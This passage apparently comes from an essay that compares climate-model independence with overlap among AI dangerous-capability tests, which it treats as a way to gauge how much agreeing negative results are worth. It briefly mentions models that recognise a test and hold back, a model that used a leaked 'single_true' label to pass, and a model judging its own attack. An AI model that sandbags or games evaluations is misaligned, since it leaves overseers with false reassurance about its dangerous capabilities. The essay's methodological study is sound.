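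The weighting also narrowed the gap between the two rounds in average climate sensitivity, which was higher in CMIP6 models than in CMIP5 models. Kuma and colleagues trace the higher average mainly to six models descended from those of the UK's Hadley Centre and a similar number from the CCM family. At least part of the increase therefore reflected which families had contributed many models, rather than a discovery that the climate is more sensitive than scientists had thought.

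Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, grouped models by their output and reached a compatible conclusion. The distribution of climate sensitivity in CMIP6 has a lower and a higher peak, and they found that the greater presence of model families had strengthened the higher one. The two studies use the same ensemble, so their findings aren't fully independent. But they use quite different definitions of which models are related, and it would be surprising if both had found the pattern by accident.

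The lower average is not necessarily closer to the truth, because weighting by ancestry corrects for how often similar models appear, not for how accurate they are. If the Hadley models were right about clouds, reducing their weight would make the average worse. Researchers need separate evidence about performance to tell whether the lower average is more accurate, and combining that evidence with ancestry raises further problems.

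### Related models that differ and unrelated models that agree

Shared code does not reliably produce similar results. Figures from the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's summary show that the two largest model families are not tightly clustered.

| Family | Models in CMIP6 | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| CCM | 17 | Wide spread around the average |
| ECMWF | 14 | Wide spread around the average |
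| Hadley Centre | 6 | Above average, with very similar feedbacks |
| UCLA | 5 | Below average |

Kuma and colleagues found much the same pattern in simulated temperatures. They compared simulations of past warming, a moderate scenario for future emissions, and two idealised experiments, one in which carbon dioxide rose suddenly and one in which it rose gradually. The Hadley models warmed more than average and the UCLA models less. Models within the CCM and ECMWF families again varied widely, and each family's average was near the middle of the whole ensemble. Models in small families tended to warm by very similar amounts.

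Some CCM models contributed to the higher average sensitivity in CMIP6, but others in the same family had low sensitivity. The Hadley family is a clearer example of related models shifting an average, because their sensitivities all fall on the same side of it.

Tuning is one reason the models in a large family can produce a wide range of results. Two centres may start from the same atmosphere code, set its parameters differently and connect it to different ocean models. AI evaluators make a comparable choice when they pick an elicitation method, which can multiply a model's score, as in Barnett and Thiergart's example of the software flaws. Two evaluators with identical tasks could therefore reach very different conclusions, and a count of shared tasks would not show the difference.

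Treating all 17 CCM models as one model would therefore be a mistake. Some of their differences may reflect real uncertainty about the climate, and giving each family a single share of the weight could discard useful information. The six Hadley models are much closer to repetitions of one another. Shared ancestry is a good reason to suspect that two models are redundant, but confirming it requires comparing their results.

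The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's own practice seems a reasonable compromise. To prepare detailed climate scenarios for Canada, its researchers used ancestry to choose an initial set of 16 models, which covers 10 of the 14 families it counts. About half of the models still come from the CCM and ECMWF families, but those families span a wide range of results, so this is easier to defend than filling half the set with models that give similar results.

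Unrelated models can also agree, ideally because they are right. Abramowitz and colleagues stress that models should agree about well-observed processes. A method that penalises every resemblance would also penalise accuracy.

Models can also produce similar results for different reasons. The CCM and ECMWF families have roughly opposite cloud feedbacks, yet their climate sensitivities spread around the same average. Katzenberger and colleagues cite research on CMIP6 models in which errors in the amount of cloud offset errors in the clouds' liquid water, making their overall effect on radiation look more accurate than it should have. Someone who compared only that overall effect could mistake two different models for near-copies. Abramowitz and colleagues note that such coincidences become less likely as researchers compare more variables at once.

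The climate evidence supports the claim that narrow methods share errors, but only as a tendency. Boé and Brands both found that models with common parts tend to be more alike. The CCM and ECMWF families show that two particular models with common code won't necessarily give the same answer.

### Better records for CMIP7

Many researchers still use crude methods to identify related models. *GCMagicc v1* (2026), which describes a fast statistical imitation of climate models, sorts 32 CMIP6 models into 13 families by the first four characters of their names. This rule groups the high-resolution and low-resolution versions of one model together, but it would separate FIO-ESM from CCSM4, which share code.

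That weakness matters because GCMagicc's developers test the system by withholding a family's simulations of the future, training on the other families and checking how well the system predicts what they withheld. If a close relative with a different name stays in the training data, the test is easier than it appears. The paper also acknowledges the more basic limit that success on an unfamiliar family of models does not show how well the system would predict the real climate.

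The next round of CMIP should allow better groupings. A draft specification, CMIP's *Essential Model Documentation* (2024), bars centres from publishing a model's CMIP7 data until they have documented the model, and CMIP guidance for modelling groups also requires this documentation. According to CMIP's *Registering a new item in the EMD*, each component has an entry that gives its version, and each model's record links to the components it uses. If two models run the same version of NEMO on the same grid, both link to the same entry. A researcher can then find the overlap with a simple search, whereas Boé had to interpret version numbers.

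The system requires centres to register their components and models, but not the families these belong to. CMIP's register of families, *Component Families*, lists 14 entries. The documentation has nine types of record, covering grids, components, families and the way a model fits together, but none for tuning. Researchers will be able to see that two centres used the same atmosphere code, but they will have to compare the output to learn whether the centres tuned that code into two different models.

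## When agreement between tests is weak evidence

When two tests are related, evaluators still have to work out how much to discount the tests' agreement. That depends on how strongly their errors are correlated, and even a small correlation can make agreement much weaker evidence.

### What correlation does to an average

Suppose $n$ tests each estimate the same quantity, such as how many steps of a cyberattack a model can complete. Each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors average zero over many cases, they all have variance $s^2$, and any two of them have correlation $r$. The variance of their sum is the $n$ separate variances plus a covariance of $rs^2$ for each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. Taking the mean divides this by $n^2$:

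$$\text{Var(mean)} = \frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

Adding tests shrinks the second term in the brackets but leaves the first alone. If $r$ is zero, only the familiar $s^2/n$ remains.

The effective number is how many independent tests would give an equally precise average. The average of $k$ independent tests has variance $s^2/k$, so setting the two variances equal gives:

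$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent tests. As the number of tests grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, which is 2 here, so even a thousand such tests would provide less evidence than two independent ones.

| Error correlation | Worth of 5 tests | Worth of 10 tests | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
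| 0 | 5 | 10 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from five tests to ten adds less than half an independent test. But two tests with a correlation of −0.2 are worth 2.5 independent ones, because one tends to be too high where the other is too low. An evaluator might produce a negative correlation by writing a second test to cover the gaps in the first.

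Here $r$ is the correlation between the tests' errors, not between their scores, which should be similar if the tests are good. The formula assumes that errors average to zero, so it does not account for the downward bias from weak elicitation.

### Five negative results

Safety decisions depend more on the chance that every test fails at once than on the precision of an average. Suppose an AI model has a dangerous capability and each of five tests misses it 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, all five miss it with probability $0.2^5 = 0.00032$, or about once in 3,100 cases.

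Now suppose the tests share a defect, such as a grader that can't read some models' answers, and it blinds all five of them 10% of the time. Each test still misses 20% of the time overall, so its miss rate $m$ when the defect is not at work must satisfy $0.1 + 0.9m = 0.2$. That makes $m$ equal to 1/9, and the probability that all five tests miss is:

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^5 \approx 0.10$$

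Checking the tests one at a time would show the same 20% miss rate whether or not they share the defect, but the whole set is about 300 times more likely to fail when they do.

To turn this into a chance of danger, start from a prior of one half, meaning that before any testing the model is as likely to be dangerous as not. Assume too that the tests never raise false alarms, so a harmless model always gets five negative results. If all five tests miss a dangerous model with probability $q$, the chance that a model with five negative results is dangerous is:

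$$\frac{0.5q}{0.5q + 0.5} = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

That is 0.03% for the independent tests and about 9% for the tests with the shared defect. The table shows results for some other combinations under the same assumptions.

| Negative results | Remaining chance of danger |
|---|---|
| One test | 17% |
| Two independent tests | 3.8% |
| Five independent tests | 0.03% |
| Five tests with the shared defect | 9.1% |
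| A hundred tests with the shared defect | 9.1% |
| Five tests with the defect and one independent test without it | 2.0% |
| Five tests, once evaluators have confirmed that the defect was not at work | 0.002% |

Two independent tests are therefore more reassuring than a hundred that share the defect. As the last two rows show, evaluators can either add a test that lacks the defect or inspect the part the tests share and confirm that it worked. Inspection works better in this example, but only because there is a single shared defect and the evaluators know where to look.

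All these figures are invented, including the prior. A lower prior would reduce both the 0.03% and the 9%, but the odds of danger would still be about 300 times higher with the shared defect.

The effective number can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the defect blinds the tests only 1% of the time, and each test still has an overall miss rate of 20%. The correlation between any two tests' misses is then 0.04, and the formula counts the five tests as equivalent to 4.3 independent ones. But the probability that all five miss is about 0.01, which is 32 times the figure for independent tests. Correlation mostly reflects the common, separate misses, so it can be low even when the rare occasions on which all the tests fail together pose a serious risk.

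### How many climate models there really are

Climate scientists relied on agreement between models for years before they did much to measure whether the models were independent. In *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) made what they call a rough survey of six leading climate journals since 1990. They found 118 articles that used agreement between models as a reason for confidence, but only one limited attempt in the literature to develop a way of measuring independence. They did not report how many of the 118 articles discussed independence, so the survey is better evidence that relying on agreement was common than that checks for independence were missing. Climate scientists have done a lot of work on the problem since then.

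Pirtle and colleagues also describe how researchers can create agreement by accident. One group studying the South Asian monsoon started with 22 models and kept the six that best simulated twentieth-century rainfall. All six projected more monsoon rain. Another group picked six models for their performance on Arctic sea ice, and only one model was on both lists. Whatever makes six models good at simulating monsoons may also make them alike, so researchers need a separate argument that the models are independent before relying on their agreement. A government that kept only the AI tests that reproduced results it already accepted would face the same problem.

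The effective number of climate models is small. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) compared 24 models from CMIP's third round with observations from 1979 to 1999. They mapped each model's errors in 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover and wind, and measured how similar the maps were. For most quantities, the average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.2 to 0.6.

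They then removed from each map the part that matched the average error of all the models, in order to look for similarities beyond it. The 24 models were still worth only 7.5 or 9 independent ones, depending on the method. When they left the common error in, the method that had given 7.5 gave between three and four. (The other method removes most of the common error automatically, so its result hardly changed.)

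The lower figure is more relevant to safety. Removing the shared error makes sense when checking which models duplicate each other. But it has to be left in when checking whether all the models could be wrong together, because agreement between them cannot reveal that error.

Pennell and Reichler's numbers use a different definition of effective number from the one above. If every pair of models has correlation $r$, the method that gave 7.5 amounts to $n/[1+(n-1)r^2]$. Squaring the correlation makes the result larger, so ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would count as 3.1 instead of 1.8. Squaring also treats opposite errors as overlap, although they improve an average. Anyone who quotes an effective number should therefore give the formula too.

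Twelve of the 24 models provided about 75% of the information in the full set. By extrapolation, a 25th would have added 1% to 1.5%, compared with about 4% for an independent model. Obvious copying explained surprisingly little of this overlap. In each of the nine pairs with clearly similar errors, the two models came from the same centre or shared code, but when Pennell and Reichler removed six of these models, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%.

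Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, reach a similar result with a different method. They start with 15 independent models and add near-copies of eight of them, which gives those eight about 1.4 times the weight of the others. The effective size, which they calculate as $1/\sum w_i^2$ for weights $w_i$ that add up to one, falls only from 15 to 14.6. They warn that this would not hold for a collection dominated by near-copies. CMIP6 is closer to that case, since three families supplied about 70% of its models.

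For AI testing, this suggests that removing duplicate tests is worth doing but may not achieve much. If the remaining tests all use the same weak elicitation, the largest shared error remains.

### Independence relative to what is already known

Annan and Hargreaves object to how climate scientists have used the word "independent". If about eight models were truly independent estimates, and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, the probability that all eight would err on the same side would be $2 \times (1/2)^8$, or 1 in 128. The models' range of climate sensitivity, 2.1 to 4.4°C, would then be more than 99% certain to contain the true value. Annan and Hargreaves find this implausible, given the limitations all climate models share.

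The objection is sound, but it is strongest against the count that leaves out the models' common error, which could put them all on the same side of the truth. With three or four effective models, the same calculation gives a 1 in 4 or 1 in 8 chance that the range misses the truth, which is easier to believe.

Their remedy is to use the definition from statistics. Two events $A$ and $B$ are independent if learning that $B$ happened does not change the probability of $A$. They are conditionally independent given $S$ if learning $B$ makes no difference to someone who already knows $S$:

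$$P(A \mid B, S) = P(A \mid S)$$

Any claim of independence must therefore specify what the person making it already knows. Annan and Hargreaves illustrate this with climate models. They imagine a researcher who has a set of unlabelled model outputs and has to guess which came from a particular model. If seeing the labelled output of a second model changes the guess, the two models are not independent for this researcher.

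They tried this on nine pairs of models, each pair from a single institute. A researcher guessing blindly would give the right output a probability of about 0.04. Giving higher probabilities to outputs that resembled those of the other model in the pair raised this to about 0.09, so the pairs were clearly dependent. The test uses no observations of the real climate, so it can't show whether related models are right.

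For AI tests, $S$ is whether the model has the dangerous capability. Suppose it does. If the five tests were independent, each would have a 20% chance of missing it, whatever the others found. With the shared defect, the chance that the next test misses it rises to 56% after one miss and to 99.9% after four, so a fifth negative result adds almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Annan and Hargreaves draw an awkward consequence from their definition, that "ignorance implies independence". If a researcher does not know how to use one result to predict another, the two are independent for that researcher. This is a reasonable account of belief but a poor basis for regulation. An evaluator who does not know that two tests use the same grader will count them as two pieces of evidence, and under this definition that count is correct. Developers are in this position with the NSA's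 classified benchmark. To fix this, evaluators should disclose what their tests are made of.

### Whether agreement can confirm anything

Philosophers of science call a result "robust" if researchers reach it in several different ways. The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic defence of robustness in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He argued that every model contains false simplifications, but if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, that result probably does not depend on any of the simplifications.

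Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, asked whether this works for projections of the future climate. She concluded that, for the climate models of the time, the arguments she examined did not show that agreement makes a hypothesis likely to be true, that it should greatly increase scientists' confidence, or that it makes their claim to have evidence more secure. The projections may still be right, but agreement adds less to their support than people tend to assume. According to the philosopher Dethier, this scepticism about projections has become the apparent consensus. He thinks the problem lies with agreement rather than the models, and expects other ways of using the models to be more informative. This seems to apply to AI testing too, where a record of how close a model came to success may be more useful than a fifth test result of "fail".

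*Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2015) defends a narrower kind of robustness, using the example of twentieth-century warming. Fourteen models that include greenhouse gases, in 58 simulations, reproduce the observed rise in temperature. Five models with only natural causes, such as volcanoes, also agree with one another, but their results are wrong. So the support for the first group must come from something other than agreement.

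Lloyd argues that the support comes from several kinds of evidence together. The models share a "causal core", the way greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy, which laboratory experiments have supported since the nineteenth century. They represent other processes, such as clouds and ocean mixing, in different ways, and each way has some evidence of its own. Their results also match temperature records. Lloyd thinks scientists can be more confident that a well-supported core is right when models that share it but differ in other ways keep producing accurate results.

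Lloyd and Parker disagree less than it may seem, because Lloyd is explaining past warming and Parker is discussing predictions that nobody can check yet. A finding that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability is more like Parker's case. Evaluators can make it more like Lloyd's by first trying their tests on models known to have the capability.

Lloyd's argument also depends on the models being sufficiently different, which she believes they usually are. Pennell and Reichler's results give some reason to doubt this, although they measured similarity between the models' errors, not the variety in assumptions that concerns Lloyd.

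Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that statistical independence is the wrong thing to look for. He discusses the formula $p^n$ for the chance that $n$ independent methods all mislead, which gives the 0.00032 in the five-test example. He objects that some of the best scientific cases of robustness do not come close to meeting the formula's requirement of independence.

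His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants, which ruled out the unusual shape of the first grains as the cause. Then he tried mineral powders, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which ruled out a life force. These experiments had nearly everything in common, so a fault in one would probably have affected the rest. They were still good evidence because each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not.

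In Schupbach's account, a new test can add support for a hypothesis when a rival also explains the earlier results but predicts a different result for the new test. If the result is the one the favoured hypothesis predicts, the rival becomes less plausible. It doesn't matter much how different the new test is overall from the earlier ones.

Winsberg (2021), in *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, considers this the best way to understand varied evidence about the climate. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines its limits where the results come from models. Models pose a difficulty because a modeller who drops one false assumption usually has to replace it with another, whereas Brown could take the pollen out of the water. AI evaluators are more like Brown, because they can change one part of a test and rerun it on the actual system.

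### Conditions for AI tests

For a set of negative results to be strong evidence that a capability is absent, each test must have detected that capability in a model known to have it. This is a fairly demanding requirement, equivalent to Lloyd's separate evidence for each part of a climate model. A test that has never detected anything may have a miss rate near 100%, in which case a negative result from it is almost no evidence that the capability is absent.

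Evaluators must also know what the tests share, which will differ from one danger to another, and allow for it when they count the results. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that two different treatments of a process in a climate model may give the same results if the rest of the model is insensitive to that process. Likewise, if an AI model gets stuck at the same kind of opening stage in two hacking tests, the tests provide only one piece of evidence about it, even if their final stages are entirely different.

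Finally, for every plausible innocent explanation of a failure, at least one test should have been able to detect it if it was true. The table applies Schupbach's idea to a model that has failed a dangerous task.

| Rival explanation for the failure | A further test that could rule it out |
|---|---|
| The model ran out of tokens | The same task with a much larger budget |
| The model refused | The same task with a version trained not to refuse |
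| The grader misread the answers | A person reads the failed answers |
| The model got stuck on a step that has little to do with the danger | The same task, starting after that step |
| The model recognised the test and held back | A task that the model cannot tell from ordinary use |

If the rival explanation is correct, the model should show the capability on the further test. If it fails again, that explanation becomes less likely. The first four tests are near-copies of the original, so counting shared components would make them look almost worthless, but they could still be more informative than a completely new suite with the same token limit.

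The last row is the hardest to satisfy. A model that recognises that one test is a test may also recognise the next, even if the tasks and software differ, because the shared defect is then in the model rather than the tests. Five independent evaluators could therefore all be falsely reassured.

Evaluators can also rule out only the explanations they have thought of. Nobody designing a hacking test would list a stray dollar sign as a possible reason for failure. Tests built by other people from different parts give some protection against such faults, because they can work where the first test didn't, even if nobody knows what was wrong with it. That protection disappears if everyone adopts the same suite.

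## How much AI evaluations already have in common

AI developers describe many of their dangerous-capability tests in system cards, the safety documents that they publish with new models. Researchers could use these cards to compile a family history of AI tests, like the one Kuma and colleagues compiled for climate models. Two AI tests can share questions, the simulated environment in which a model works, the software that runs the tests, a grader, an elicitation method, a threat scenario or a supplier. The autumn 2026 cards show a lot of overlap in questions, environments and suppliers, and less in software and elicitation.

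### Who uses which test

The table covers 31 named tests. Most come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, both published in September. Meta's biology tests come from the scorecard in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), published in June. Its hacking tests come from *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, in which the security company Irregular describes its own testing of a later Meta model, so Meta's list is probably incomplete. The table leaves out Google DeepMind, whose *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) dates from the previous autumn and covers an older generation of models.

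| Field | Test | Maker | Developers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI | 3 |
| Biology | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Not named; SecureBio ran it for OpenAI | Meta, OpenAI | 2 |
| Biology | ProtocolQA | FutureHouse | Meta, OpenAI | 2 |
| Biology | AAV capsid packaging | Dyno Therapeutics | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
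| Biology | VCT-v2, WCB, ReproBAIT, Advanced Screening Evasion | Not named; SecureBio ran them | OpenAI | 1 each |
| Biology | Long-form virology tasks | Anthropic with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Anthropic | 1 |
| Biology | DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion | SecureBio | Anthropic | 1 |
| Biology | RNA sequence design | Dyno Therapeutics | Anthropic | 1 |
| Biology | WMDP, MBCT | Not named in the scorecard | Meta | 1 each |
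| Biology | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | OpenAI | 1 |
| Biology | TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI | OpenAI | 1 |
| Biology | SHP2 protein function | OpenAI, with data from Velocity Bio | OpenAI | 1 |
| Biology | Coronavirus–ACE2 cell entry | OpenAI, with data from an unnamed academic | OpenAI | 1 |
| Biology | Phage–plasmid co-evolution | OpenAI; source of data not named | OpenAI | 1 |
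| Biology | Protein binding (being retired) | OpenAI; source of data not named | OpenAI | 1 |
| Biology | DNA design (being retired) | OpenAI, using Nucleobench | OpenAI | 1 |
| Cyber | ExploitBench | Lee and Brumley | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Cyber | ExploitGym | UC Berkeley, with other institutes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| Cyber | CyScenarioBench, Atomic suite | Irregular | Meta, OpenAI | 2 each |
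| Cyber | FrontierCyber | Not named; Irregular ran it | OpenAI | 1 |
| Cyber | SEC-Bench Pro, SRE-Bench | Not named | OpenAI | 1 each |
| Cyber | ExploitBench Internal Port, Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | OpenAI | 1 each |
| Cyber | OSS-Fuzz evaluation | Anthropic, using a Google software collection | Anthropic | 1 |
| Cyber | Firefox 147 | Anthropic and Mozilla | Anthropic | 1 |

Eight of the 31 tests, four in each field, are used by two or more developers. All eight come at least partly from outside the companies. Concentration is greater by supplier than by test, because SecureBio made or ran eight of the 20 biology tests.

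The gaps in the "Maker" column matter most for unpublished data. If another developer obtained the same phage–plasmid data, nobody outside the companies could tell that the two tests were related. Credits can also be incomplete. For the VCT, OpenAI credits only SecureBio, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 left out the Center for AI Safety's part until Anthropic added it two days later.

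Some developers disclose much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) listed more than ten biology and chemistry evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek's R1. For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with a reporting standard. They chose those reports because they were among the most detailed. Any count like the one above therefore describes the more open part of the industry.

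### SecureBio and the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. OpenAI's version of the nonprofit's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, some with images. Virologists who had PhDs or were studying for them wrote and reviewed the questions. The grading is all-or-nothing, as in the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test.

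In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the EU AI Office had chosen it to develop tests for biological threats. This was its second major government contract for such work, after one from CAISI. The European contract is part of an AI Office tender. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the winning consortium, which also includes SaferAI. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors.

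Over three years, SecureBio will bring established tests such as the VCT into the Commission's assessment framework and build new ones for threats that existing tests miss. It will also check the quality of tests, measure how human experts perform on them and build the software to run them. The wider consortium will produce threat scenarios and thresholds, assess AI models and help standardise how the Commission reports these risks. One group of suppliers could therefore influence nearly every part of an official biology test, from the scenario to the human score used for comparison.

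Anthropic already uses the VCT in legal compliance. It is one of three automated tests for the company's lower biological threshold, the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. That threshold is in both Anthropic's own safety policy and the framework that documents how the company meets the EU Code of Practice and California's law. If the AI Office then checked the same model with the VCT, the company's and the regulator's results would both come from the same set of questions.

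CAISI may also use the VCT, but SecureBio's announcement does not specify which tests the American contract covers. If CAISI does use it, three apparently separate findings, from a company and two governments, could rest on the same questions and answer key.

A government could still usefully rerun a company's evaluation, because it might find that the company had misreported its score, prompted the model badly or tested a different version from the one it released. But the rerun would use the same questions and answer key, so it would not reveal wrong answers in the key or dangerous skills that the questions leave out.

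At present these errors are unlikely to cause false reassurance, because the leading models do well on the VCT. The 36 virologists who took it averaged 22.1%, while Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra 56%. Their developers apply stronger biological safeguards partly because of these results. If the VCT is misleading about these models, it is more likely to overstate the danger than understate it. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies with people may eventually change its conclusion.

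False reassurance would again be a danger if a developer tried to remove this knowledge from a model and then used the VCT to show that it had succeeded. The model might have lost only the knowledge that the VCT tests and kept other dangerous knowledge, which repeating the VCT would not reveal.

### The same questions with different pass marks

Developers that use the same test questions can still interpret the scores differently. Anthropic considers a VCT score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. But both thresholds are based on the same 36 virologists, so both would be distorted if that group were unrepresentative of experts.

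Scores also depend on how the evaluator counts refusals. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% when OpenAI counted refusals as failures and 63.1% when it counted them as correct answers. Excluding the refused questions would give about 60%. SecureBio excludes them in its own testing and reported 57.8% for a pre-release version. None of these choices changes the verdict on Astra, but they could change it for a model closer to the pass mark.

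The software that runs a test usually matters less than the test's content. Anthropic recently updated its software for the VCT, which allows a rare comparison with the questions held fixed. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% under the old version to 55% under the new one, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. The change reversed the order of the models but left both far above the experts' average.

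Evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different tests. OpenAI ran four tests of the laboratory skills that it thinks a novice would need to make a known biological weapon. With refusals counted as successes, Astra scored above OpenAI's mark on three of the tests, including the VCT, but on ProtocolQA it scored 45%, below the mark of 54%. An evaluator who used only ProtocolQA could have reached the opposite conclusion from one who used only the VCT.

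Shared questions are therefore a bigger concern than a shared framework such as Inspect, unless the software misreads answers, as it did with the dollar sign. Evaluators can check whether a shared part affects the outcome by replacing it, rerunning the test and seeing whether the model's pass or fail result changes.

### Hacking tests with common raw material

Several cyber tests with different names also draw on the same software. ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley published in 2026, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. V8 also provides 181 of the 869 flaws in ExploitGym. The 183 flaws in SEC-Bench Pro come from V8 and SpiderMonkey, the equivalent engine in Firefox. Anthropic's in-house Firefox test uses SpiderMonkey too. Some of ExploitGym's other targets come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for finding bugs in open-source software, which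 also supplied the programs for another Anthropic test.

A model that had learned a lot about V8 from its training data would have an advantage on several of these tests, even though their tasks differ and they may not contain the same V8 flaws. OpenAI found signs of this on ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100%. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different V8 flaw and used that instead.

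OpenAI responded by building a version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI concluded that Astra is dangerously good at hacking, and this test is stronger evidence for that than another test based on old flaws would have been.

A shared grader can also give its users the same errors. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro, which it had used for an earlier model, could not reliably identify the cause of a crash. This limited how accurate the results could be. OpenAI has since added an AI agent that checks the cause, and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. If the maintainer adopts the change, other users will benefit, which is an advantage of sharing a grader.

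In ExploitGym, an AI judge checks whether a successful attack used the intended flaw. When Anthropic runs the test, the judge is the same model that carried out the attack. Two developers doing this would have different judges, so they would not share one judge's mistakes. But each model would be judging its own attack, and if it misidentified the intended flaw while attacking, it could make the same mistake while judging and approve the result.

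AI companies still mostly devise their own elicitation methods. Anthropic ran ExploitBench with its makers' standard software, once normally and once with prompts to keep trying whenever the model gave up early. The prompts raised the average from 11.8 to 12.6 of 16 possible steps. OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure and combined the progress from five attempts at each flaw. The two companies' scores are therefore not comparable, but using different elicitation makes it less likely that both would miss the same ability.

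OpenAI and Anthropic both elicit capabilities by testing "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. These versions can perform worse than the ordinary ones. Anthropic suspects that its helpful-only version had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the released model. OpenAI's scored 0.35 on the SHP2 protein test, compared with 0.40 for the ordinary version, although it did slightly better on two other biology tests. Testing both versions and using the higher score, as OpenAI did for SHP2, is a simple precaution.

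### Common threat scenarios and a common gap

Before choosing tests, developers decide which dangers to look for, and their lists are similar. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Google DeepMind's framework covers cybersecurity, AI research, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and it includes some exploratory work on misalignment.

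OpenAI and Anthropic also divide biological danger in much the same way. Both set a lower threshold for models that help people with little expertise make known weapons and a higher one for models that help create new weapons. This similarity may reflect good advice from the same specialists, but it also means that a threat outside both descriptions would probably be missing from both companies' tests.

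Chemical weapons are a gap in both companies' automated testing. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it also uses the results as indicators of chemical danger. Anthropic's automated tests for chemical and biological weapons are all biological. Anthropic also asks chemistry experts to work with the model, but in September two of them rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and a third gave it zero, a disagreement that neither company's automated tests would settle.

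Both companies concluded that their model falls below the higher biological threshold. Both also used a test from Dyno Therapeutics about AAV, a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The model has to predict which changes to the virus's outer shell will still let it assemble.

The two versions differ considerably. OpenAI gives the model web access and 5,000 examples with measured results. Anthropic gives it neither measured examples of that virus type nor internet access in the basic version of the test. Anthropic's pass mark is the score of ESM-2, a free protein model, and Mythos 5.1 beat it. OpenAI sets its pass mark at 0.600, well above ESM-2's 0.288, and Astra fell short with 0.528. Astra would have passed if OpenAI had used ESM-2's score, although the measured examples made its task easier.

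Despite their common supplier, the companies also based their conclusions on different kinds of evidence. OpenAI relied on four automated tests, and Astra scored below the mark on all of them. Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's mark on the AAV test. On the RNA design test, its average exceeded the lower mark, the 75th percentile of human participants, but not the higher mark, the best participant's score. Anthropic still concluded that the model falls short, mainly because experts who worked with it found its ideas unoriginal and its strategic judgement poor.

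*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but warns that the level of testing behind it will probably be too shallow for more powerful models. It urges Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties. That would not add variety if the other developers all hired the same third party.

### What developers build for themselves

Custom tests are common. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions based on 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. Its Sandbox Bench has 22 hacking challenges, and all but one use flaws unknown to the public. In separate exercises, OpenAI's experts let Astra attack a browser and an operating system without suggesting how, and it broke into both. Anthropic's exercise with Frontier Design Group paired biologists with AI specialists to see whether the pairs could match specialists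 in plant disease.

Google DeepMind also has its own hacking tests. The November edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists a set of eight challenges that measure skill in reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security.

A custom test isn't necessarily better. In OpenAI's protein-binding test, the model had to find the working proteins among five candidates without being told how many worked. Some early versions of the model inferred that only one did, because a label in the software contained the words "single_true". The leak affected only OpenAI's results. The company found it by reading records of the runs and is retiring the test.

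### Concentration in the wider field

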